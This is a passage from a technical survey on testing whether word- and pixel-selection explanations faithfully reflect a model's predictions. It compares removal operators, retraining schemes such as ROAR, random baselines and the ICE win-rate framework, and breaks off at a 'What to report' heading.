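At a threshold of 0.6, this method finds "nice" and then "good" in the example. At 0.7, it finds only "nice", so whether the backup is visible depends on the threshold. In one real beer review with a positive prediction for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets. Masking any one would have left two others, each enough for the same decision.

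Masking every word before restoring any is useful because the output does not always fall steadily. When Carter and colleagues masked the pixels of a handwritten 9, the classifier's probability dropped below the threshold of 0.7 and later rose above it again with fewer pixels visible. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a larger subset than necessary.

For 100 words, finding the first subset takes about 5,000 runs of the model, far more than a single comprehensiveness test but manageable. The search saves runs by not trying every combination and by requiring that the subsets share no words, so it can miss real alternatives. In "Tastes good, refreshing", it would find "Tastes" with one of the other two words and then stop, because the other subset also contains "Tastes". Like any search for minimal sufficient subsets, it also leaves out cancelling words.

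*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes searching for one small set that is both sufficient and necessary in the stronger sense. In the example, this set would be "nice" and "good" together, so the rationale would include the backup. Finding the best such set is also intractable in general, and practical methods only approximate it. Even checking a finished rationale can take a lot of computation. Camburu notes that it is an open question whether a tester can confirm that a selection is minimal without trying all of its subsets. A selection of 20 words has more than a million subsets.

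## Does the prediction change because evidence is gone or because the input is unnatural?

Removing words takes away evidence, but it also creates an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning a text unlike the training data. Without "moving" and "superb", the film review reads "The first act drags, but the story is and the cast is." If the probability of "positive" then falls, the cause may be the loss of the praise, or the classifier may be responding erratically to the broken sentence. The comprehensiveness score doesn't separate these two causes.

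In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Much of the evidence was therefore still in the pictures, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

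Masking parts of an input can also push predictions towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) shows medical scans in which masking unimportant regions shifts predictions towards "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An ablation test would then overstate how faithful a rationale for "tumour" is and understate how faithful one for "healthy" is. The paper proposes a correction for this shift.

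Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the case against unnatural inputs needs a further step. They argue that for one particular trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and they are concerned that on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the network's random starting weights.

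In one thought experiment, a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a rationale, the tester replaces the word with a mask token, which the classifier has never seen. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 and happens to give the mask token 0.50. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is then 0.45. If a classifier from another training run gives the mask token 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "superb".

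### What each removal operator leaves behind

Testers can choose a removal operator that does less damage, but each one leaves or adds something:

| Operator | What happens to the word | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears and the gap closes. | The text is shorter, and words that were apart become neighbours. |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its position. | The length stays the same, but the model may hardly know the placeholder. |
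| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it. | The position remains, with a representation that no real word has. |
| Attention mask | Other words can no longer draw on its representation. | The text stays the same, but the model works with fewer connections than usual. |
| Replacement text | Another model writes something in its place. | The text reads naturally, but the new words can restore the old evidence or add new evidence. |

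Hase and colleagues compared these operators on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for sentence pairs and film-review sentences, removing the same randomly chosen words with each operator. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask token. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token. Averaging the predictions over many possible replacement texts regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best operator did.

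When different ablation methods remove the same words, some researchers treat lower accuracy as a sign that the input is more unnatural. This inference is less reliable when the method replaces the words with new text, because a fluent new word can lower accuracy by supporting the wrong class.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured unnaturalness more directly. They studied Gemma, a small language model from Google, in two versions. One was fine-tuned, meaning trained further, to classify film-review sentences, and the other was a general version that follows instructions. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three explanation methods:

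| Replacement | Fine-tuned version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Text from an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Token for unknown words | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

The attention mask and mask token, which did best for BERT and RoBERTa, were thus a poor choice for the general version of Gemma. The low figures for the fine-tuned version are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural style. Because the model's own probabilities are used to detect unnatural inputs, the figures may be low only because fine-tuning made detection worse.

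In their faithfulness test, the editor rewrites the words an explanation ranks highest, starting with 10% of the text and going up to 50%, until the predicted label changes. A better explanation should need fewer changes. But the editor is told which label to produce, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may insert shortcuts the predictor relies on. A changed label shows that new words in those positions can alter the prediction, but does not establish that the old words supported it. *ICE* found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between operators. It raises the opposite concern, that replacement words may preserve some of the original evidence and make a rationale look less faithful than it is.

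Image ablation involves a similar choice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, compares black and white patches, whose values lie outside the range of intensities in the test scans, with patches at each scan's minimum intensity. It also tests an attention mask, which removes patches from the computation without painting over them.

### Removing and retraining

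Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new model for the altered inputs. Their method, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
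4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

The new classifiers are trained on images with pixels removed, so missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar input. If the ranking puts informative pixels first, accuracy should fall faster when the top-ranked pixels are removed than when random pixels are.

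Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on photographs of birds, food and the varied objects in ImageNet. With retraining, three popular methods did worse than random at every removal level: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average gradients between a black image and the real one) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). They also did no better than a filter that marks edges without using the classifier. All three had seemed to work when the classifier wasn't retrained.

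Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than choosing pixels at random. Both add noise to an image 15 times and compute a gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients themselves, did no better than random choice. Hooker and colleagues also tried retraining with only the top-ranked pixels kept, but the methods' scores then barely differed.

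These results don't prove that the three popular methods were unfaithful. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A new classifier can partly make up for a missing pixel by using its neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores.

The holes can also reveal the class. If an explanation highlights a bird's outline, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained classifier can infer the class just from where pixels are missing. This resembles encoding by a selector, but here it makes the explanation look worse because accuracy stays high. Random holes don't reveal the class, so leakage may be one reason some methods scored below random.

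### Explaining one model by training another

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained models, not the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. That is less certain if an unusual training run led the original model to ignore a useful feature that most others learn to use. Removing the feature would still lower the average accuracy of retrained models, so ROAR would give a good score to an explanation that wrongly highlighted that feature.

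The opposite error can occur in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Each example has 16 features, of which only four contain information about the label. Feature $i$ is

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $a_i$ is zero for the twelve uninformative features. Removing those twelve first quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded the worst possible ranking.

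But all 16 features contain the same random noise, $\eta$. A linear model fitted to these data will generally use the twelve uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing the twelve therefore takes away information the original model used. The retrained model does well because it can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR correctly shows that the task doesn't require the other twelve, but the drop in performance without retraining more accurately reflects what the original model used.

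### Substitutes and the recursive version

Retraining also makes redundant features a bigger problem. A model that used only one of two equivalent features can learn to use the other when the first is removed. If accuracy stays high, the tester can't tell whether the explanation chose useless features or useful ones with substitutes. Hooker and colleagues hoped to detect redundancy by a sharp fall in accuracy once the last substitute was removed.

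*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation might rank "great" highest and "movie" second. After ROAR masks both, a retrained classifier can still predict the sentiment from "liked".

Their *Recursive ROAR* updates the ranking after every round. It masks the top 10% of words, retrains the classifier, and uses the explanation method to rank the remaining words for the new classifier. If that classifier now relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank that word first, and the next round removes it. On the artificial data with 16 features, Recursive ROAR exactly matched the known correct order when the rankings came from a linear model's weights, while ordinary ROAR did not. On real data, Recursive ROAR can still miss substitutes because it removes several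 words at a time.

Madsen and colleagues summarise each method's performance with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance at full masking}}$$

where the curves show the performance of the retrained models as more words disappear. Zero means no better than random. They tested up to four explanation methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and a simpler recurrent network with attention. For sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa but −13.9% with the recurrent network. On a difficult set of artificial reading questions, they scored −27.9% with RoBERTa and 25.9% with the recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, and that testers have to measure faithfulness for each combination of model and task.

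Their method leaves two of ROAR's problems unsolved. It still evaluates a type of model rather than a single trained model, because every round trains a new one. It can also still leak the label. They explain the correct label for each text, so "bad" may be removed from negative reviews but remain in positive ones that say "not bad". The word "bad" then becomes a sign of a positive review. They argue that this leakage can make an explanation method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

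### Training on masked inputs from the start

Developers can train a model to handle missing words before testing, instead of retraining it for each explanation. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On texts with missing words, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared.

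The tester can then run the ordinary ablation test on this model. Unlike EVAL-X, the separate judge that also trains on random masks, this approach tests the model that makes the predictions. Ablation scores often got worse after this training. LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points across all five datasets in the main results. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unnatural inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme when the model hasn't been trained on inputs with missing words.

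A model trained to predict from 5% of a text may instead have learned to use more substitutes for any one rationale, so that removing it really does matter less. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from the loss of an artefact, and it compares raw scores across different models.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) uses a similar design and tests more carefully whether it works. Models like RoBERTa are pretrained with mask tokens, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, and training for a specific task may undo what they learned about the token. The researchers leave half of each training batch intact. In the other half, they mask words at random, at a rate between 0% and 100% chosen for each text.

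Training with masks did not lower accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets, but it took up to about twice as long and was sometimes unstable for the larger RoBERTa on artificial reading questions. With every word masked, a model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. Ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than that, while those trained with masks reached that level.

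Masking the words an explanation picks is different from masking at random, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also tested statistically whether the masked inputs were out of distribution. The test compares the model's internal representations of each test text with those of randomly masked texts from a separate set. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. The test can find evidence that inputs are out of distribution, but passing it doesn't prove that they are in distribution.

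They then update the ranking after each removal, as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining. On film-review sentences, plain gradients scored 40.4%, compared with 26.1% in Recursive ROAR. The two figures come from different models, so the increase could reflect a change in the model as well as a better measurement. Methods that identify important words by masking them scored highest, which the researchers expected because these methods benefit from the model's training with masks.

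The main objection is that developers have changed the model to suit the test. If a bank wants to explain a classifier it already uses, the results for a new version trained with masks may not apply. The objection is much weaker if the bank replaces its classifier with the new version, because the tested model then makes the decisions. The design of Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also depends on models that have already learned to handle mask tokens, so it doesn't apply directly to models trained only to predict the next word.

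### Limiting how much is removed

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) combines random masks with a limit on how much of the input is removed. It fine-tunes a copy of the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, and uses that copy to compare every explanation method. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, the copy can't learn to predict the class from which features an explanation removes. Fine-tuning once also takes less compute than retraining for each method.

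During the test, they never remove more features than the copy saw missing in training. If fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of the input's $n$ features, and the rationale contains $s$ features, the share of the rationale they remove is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share they would have liked to remove. For a rationale of 40 words in a text of 100, with $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.25. The tester removes ten random words from the rationale instead of twenty, and averages the results over different random choices.

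To check the test itself, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues started with explanations from established methods and replaced between 0% and 100% of each with noise. More noise should mean a worse explanation, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on two image collections when it removed the highest-ranked pixels. Here 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse:

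| Images and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | Limited removal without fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps from one of the network's later layers. ROAR ranked the noisier Grad-CAM heatmaps higher on both datasets. Most of the improvement came from limiting removal, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

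This check assumes that the original explanations were good, and it shows only that a test can detect added noise. A systematically wrong explanation might still score well. The limit on how much can be removed also leaves part of a large rationale in the input, where it can substitute for the missing part.

On film-review sentences and yes-or-no questions, plain removal already recovered the order almost perfectly. The researchers therefore recommend simpler tests for text models that tolerate missing words, and suggest first checking a model's tolerance by measuring its accuracy at several masking levels.

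### Replacing features with adversarial values

*Adversarial Information Masking* (AIM; Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tries to improve the values that replace removed features. Setting features to zero can create artificial patches in an image or sudden silence in a recording. Interpolation, which fills gaps using the surrounding values, looks more natural but may reconstruct some of the evidence. AIM avoids both problems by taking replacement values from an *adversarial* copy of the input, in which small changes to the features push the model towards a wrong answer.

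The tester makes an altered copy of the input in ten steps, each of which increases the model's error while limiting how far any value can move. The changes are just strong enough that replacing all the features reduces accuracy to about chance. The tester then replaces only the selected features in the original input with their values from the copy. Replacing the highest-ranked features first should lower accuracy faster than replacing the lowest-ranked first.

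With random rankings, the two orders should do equally well, so any average gap between them comes from the test itself. These were the gaps on images, audio and EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain), as a share of the accuracy lost when everything is replaced:

| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
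| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG, by electrode | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG, by time | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG, by frequency | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

AIM's gaps were small throughout, but replacing with zeros gave gaps that were just as small on images and nearly as small on audio. This check can also fail to detect damage that affects both orders equally. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced random parts of images, up to half of each image, with zeros, the average loss was 76% of the loss from replacing everything, compared with 53% with AIM.

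They also ranked the explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important features first and once by removing the least important first. AIM produced the closest agreement between the two rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of data and model, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a test can be consistent and still biased. The choice of operator also affected the conclusions. On audio spectrograms, the methods that ranked best under interpolation and zeros were among the worst under AIM.

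Adversarial values are also unusual, because they are chosen to mislead the model. A fall in accuracy shows that the model is sensitive to changes in those features, but the original evidence may still be largely present. AIM uses gradients to find the changes, so it could also favour gradient-based explanations. Hsieh and colleagues did not test language models or data in which the relevant features are known.

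### Which remedy answers which objection

The remedies differ in whether they test the original model, prevent damage from unfamiliar inputs, and deal with substitutes:

| Remedy | Tests the original model? | Prevents damage from unfamiliar inputs? | Deals with substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | No | Yes, by retraining, but the holes can leak the label | No |
| Recursive ROAR | No | Yes, with the same risk of leakage | Mostly |
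| Training with masks | Only if developers use that model for the real predictions | Largely | Yes, if the tester updates the ranking after each removal |
| F-Fidelity | No, a fine-tuned copy | Largely, by limiting removal | No |
| Replacement text | Yes | Mostly, but the new words can add evidence | No |
| AIM | Yes | Partly, because adversarial values are also unusual | No |

For a classifier already in use, replacement text and AIM at least test the model that needs explaining. If developers can still choose how to train the classifier, masked training lets them test that same model with far less disruption from missing words.

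## How large must the effect be before it counts?

A comprehensiveness score of 0.23 has no fixed meaning, whichever removal operator a tester uses, because removing random words can also give a score above zero, as it did on ERASER's film reviews. Testers usually compare the score with a *random baseline*, the score from removing the same number of randomly chosen words in the same test.

### Scores that rise on unfamiliar text

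Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on one collection of reviews, then tested it on that collection and two others. The faithfulness scores often improved on the unfamiliar reviews. They had expected explanations to become less faithful there, where predictions also become less accurate.

The table shows normalised comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, averaged over four rationale lengths. DeepLift scores words by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. The lead is each method's score minus the score for random words.

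| Test reviews | Random words | DeepLift | DeepLift's lead | Scaled attention | Scaled attention's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Long film reviews | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

DeepLift's lead over random words is the same on Yelp as on the other datasets. Its faithfulness scores rise outside Yelp, but those of random words rise just as much, because the classifier was more sensitive to missing words in unfamiliar reviews. Scaled attention's lead, however, nearly doubles on the long film reviews, and the baseline can't explain that increase.

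Some methods scored lower than randomly selected words. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on grocery reviews, random words scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Only scaled attention beat random selection in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random selection, and they suggest that a larger lead means a more faithful explanation. The size of the lead is a less reliable guide across datasets, because Edin and colleagues showed that the highest achievable score also varies.

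The random baseline has to remove as many words as the rationale does. Sun compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and longer spans, which would normally remove different amounts of text. He therefore equalises the number of words removed and gives the random baseline the same average number. Shape can matter too. If the rationale is one continuous phrase, a random phrase is a fairer comparison than random words scattered across the text.

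Random selection is also a weak baseline. A method that always picked adjectives would probably beat it on film reviews without using the classifier. Beating random words is therefore a minimum requirement. A stricter test is to beat a non-random rule that ignores the model, like the edge filter Hooker and colleagues used for images.

### Fifty random selections per text

*ICE*, a framework from March 2026, uses the random baseline as a statistical test. It first calculates how much of the prediction survives when the model sees only the rationale:

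$$\text{retention} = \frac{m(r) - m(\varnothing)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}$$

This is one minus the normalised sufficiency score, so higher is better. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 for "positive". The words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50. Retention is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

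The tester then draws 50 random selections of the same size and calculates their retention the same way. If the rationale beats 46 of them, its *win rate* is 46/50, or 92%.

The paper calls this strong faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The *p*-value estimates how often a random selection would do at least as well as the rationale:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random selections that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{all random selections}} = \frac{1 + 4}{1 + 50} \approx 0.098$$

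That result misses the common standard of 0.05. The phrase also has only five words, so there are only ten possible pairs. About one random draw in ten will be the rationale itself, which counts as a tie, not a win. Even the best pair would therefore win only about 90% of the time on average, and a pair chosen at random would win about 45%. Such ties become rare in longer texts.

A win rate doesn't show how large the effect is. If a rationale retained 51% of the prediction and every random selection retained 50%, the rationale would win every comparison, but by only one percentage point. *ICE* adds an effect size, which divides the rationale's lead by the standard deviation of the random scores. If the random scores are close together, the effect size can be very large even when the lead is small, so readers also need to see the lead itself.

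Averaging over many cases gives more certainty about a method, but not about each of its explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested explanations of a forecasting model on 30 sales series. Masking the highest-ranked positions first damaged the forecasts much faster than masking in random order, and the average difference was statistically significant. Individual series still departed substantially from that average, so a manager who wants to know why the model made one particular forecast can't rely on the average alone.

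### What the win rates showed

The main experiments in *ICE* used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The English datasets were short film-review sentences (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). For 500 texts from each dataset, the researchers kept the 20% of words ranked highest by attention or gradients. They either deleted the other words or replaced them with text from other examples, filtered to remove words that typically indicate a label.

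These are the average win rates for attention on two of the datasets:

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
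| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks highly faithful under deletion but slightly worse than random under replacement. The win rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7% under deletion to 83.4% under replacement. A tester who only deleted words would have found attention slightly better than gradients, but one who only replaced them would have found it much worse.

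That 44-point gap is an outlier. Attention's win rate was higher under deletion than under replacement in two thirds of the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. On the long reviews, it was higher under replacement for four of the seven models. The researchers think this is because deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages the text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

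They recommend reporting both operators and trusting results more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen on e-SNLI. Agreement makes it less likely that one operator's side effects produced the result, but the two could still share a bias because both test a rationale in a context the original author never wrote.

### Worse than random, or just near chance?

In 18 of the 56 settings that used deletion, the average win rate was below 50%. *ICE* calls these explanations "anti-faithful" (worse than random) and warns that they mislead users. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. But only gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%) were below 40%, and the paper's own colour scheme treats win rates between 40% and 60% as random.

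Nine of the 18 were within five points of 50%. The paper's confidence intervals for five other or more extreme settings extend roughly two to six points either way, so many of these results are probably indistinguishable from chance. An explanation at chance level is useless as a guide to the model, but it doesn't systematically point to the wrong words.

Even the lowest of the English results is hard to interpret. In a separate experiment with three differently worded prompts, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI answers right, and guessing among three classes would get about 33%. The win rate for gradients was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% across the three prompts, so a developer who tested only one prompt could have reached either conclusion about gradients.

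An average near 50% can also hide consistent failures. Gradients for Llama 3.1 averaged 46.0% on the short film reviews, but on the phrase with "gorgeous, witty, seductive", they selected "a" and lost to every random selection under both operators. The average can look like guesswork when some rationales nearly always lose and others nearly always win.

Agreement with human highlights did not help identify faithful explanations. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, the correlation between a rationale's overlap with human-marked words and its win rate was never stronger than 0.04. These are only three models on one dataset, and GPT-2 performed at chance, but the other two show the same pattern.

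All of these win rates measure sufficiency, because the model receives only the rationale or the rationale surrounded by unrelated text. A rationale that loses to random selections on these tests could still have high comprehensiveness.

The researchers also tested BERT with 100 random selections per text and counted how many individual rationales were significantly better than random. On IMDB, 57.4% of the gradient rationales and 33.2% of the attention rationales passed. On the short film reviews, 11.4% of the LIME rationales passed, and none from the other three methods did. On e-SNLI, BoolQ and MultiRC, no rationale from any method passed.

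Those zeros may overstate the failure. With 100 random selections, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. Under the correction the paper describes for testing many texts at once, none of 500 texts can pass unless about 50 of them reach this minimum. Dozens of rationales could therefore beat every random selection, and the reported rate would still be 0%. Using more random selections per text would solve this but would require running the model more times.

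### When measures rank methods differently

Rationales that beat a random baseline on one measure may still do poorly on another. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier that predicted, with an F1 score of 0.77, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They focused on two rationale extraction methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC, developed earlier by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for a mask that makes the rationale sufficient, comprehensive and compact. ISR tries several scoring methods and rationale lengths on each text and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

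| Method | Normalised sufficiency (lower is better) | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 score from the rationale alone (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ISR | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Attention | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

MaRC is clearly best on the two normalised scores, where attention is no better than random. But attention's rationales preserve most of the classifier's accuracy, while MaRC's preserve much less. The F1 score is based on correct labels and the normalised scores measure confidence, so a rationale can keep the label right even when the model's confidence in that label falls sharply.

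The methods also selected different amounts of text, which could have affected the normalised scores. Namazov and colleagues therefore ran ROAR, which removes the same share of the text for every method. On this test, attention ranked first and ISR did better than MaRC. Namazov and colleagues suggest that MaRC and ISR are good at finding useful passages but worse at ranking single words. ROAR also evaluates retrained classifiers, so its ranking could differ from those of the other tests even if all the tests worked perfectly.

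Random selections had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45, so removing arbitrary text already took away almost half of what the case description contributed to the classifier. ISR's 0.62 is 0.17 higher, and would look much more impressive without this random baseline.

A legal expert then judged the rationales for ten cases without seeing the rest of the text. Nine of the ten ISR rationales and seven of the ten MaRC rationales neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one. Many were fragments, such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13". A second expert, who chose rationales for the same cases, mostly marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages.

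The sample is small, with ten cases and one judge, and the judge assessed plausibility. The judgment doesn't contradict MaRC's good faithfulness scores, because a classifier may depend on dates and broken phrases.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between measures arises because the definition of faithfulness doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank rationales in opposite orders, and they extend the proof to a third measure, infidelity, which measures how closely the feature scores predict the change in output when the input changes. A bank that must name the factors behind a refusal may therefore need a different measure from a developer who is looking for a misleading clue.

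Some measures also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes a test of whether the feature scores add up to the change in the model's output. Methods built to have this property pass automatically, even if they divide the total incorrectly among the features.

### Testing the measures themselves

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* proposes comparing measures by their *diagnosticity*, the probability that a measure ranks the more faithful of two explanations first. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, the test pairs explanations from established methods with random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other measures, according to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023).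 But the test assumes that the established method is nearly always more faithful than random selection, and the many win rates near 50% in *ICE* cast doubt on this for some models.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) avoid the assumption by changing the facts a language model works from. They give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful to the first copy but not to the second, so a good measure should score it higher for the first.

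The measures tested were for written explanations, not selected words, so the results bear on rationales only by analogy. In tests on four tasks with two models, the best measure varied. The most reliable overall was the drop in the probability of the model's answer when its written reasoning is replaced with dots. Its diagnosticity ranged from 0.56 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 for random scoring.

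The sharpest contrast came from CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. When the models reasoned before answering an analogy task, CC-SHAP scored 0.94 for one model and 0.32 for the other. Zaman and Srivastava consider the results for that task unreliable because the models often didn't adopt the changed facts. Without that task, the dots measure looks more consistent, though it still did worse than CC-SHAP for one model on multi-step reasoning questions.

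In most cases, measures based on the probability also did better than versions that recorded only whether the answer changed. On simple fact-checking, the dots measure scored 0.83 with probabilities and 0.50 without them.

### How the choice of *k* can reverse a ranking

A comparison can also depend on *k*, here the share of words in the rationale. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a classifier trained on film-review sentences. When they removed the 2% of words that attention ranked highest, the classifier lost no confidence, so attention scored 0.00 on comprehensiveness, the worst of the five methods. Random words scored 0.11. At 20%, attention scored 0.34 and tied for second place, while random words scored 0.22. In a sentence of up to 50 words, 2% is at most one word, so the comparison at 2% depends entirely on which word each method picks.

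*ICE* shows a reversal between two methods for GPT-2 on German texts. These are the win rates:

| Share of words kept | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47.2% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Gradients | 54.5% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 42.0% |

Gradients lead at 10%, and attention leads from 20% onwards. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a different result, 34.2%, for the same model, language and method at 20%. For GPT-2's attention on French texts, the two results differ even more, at 49.0% and 15.8%.

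Averaging scores over several rationale lengths, as DeYoung and colleagues do, hides the length at which the ranking of two methods reverses. Someone who plans to show users three words should compare methods by their scores at three words, even if another method has the better average.

### What to report

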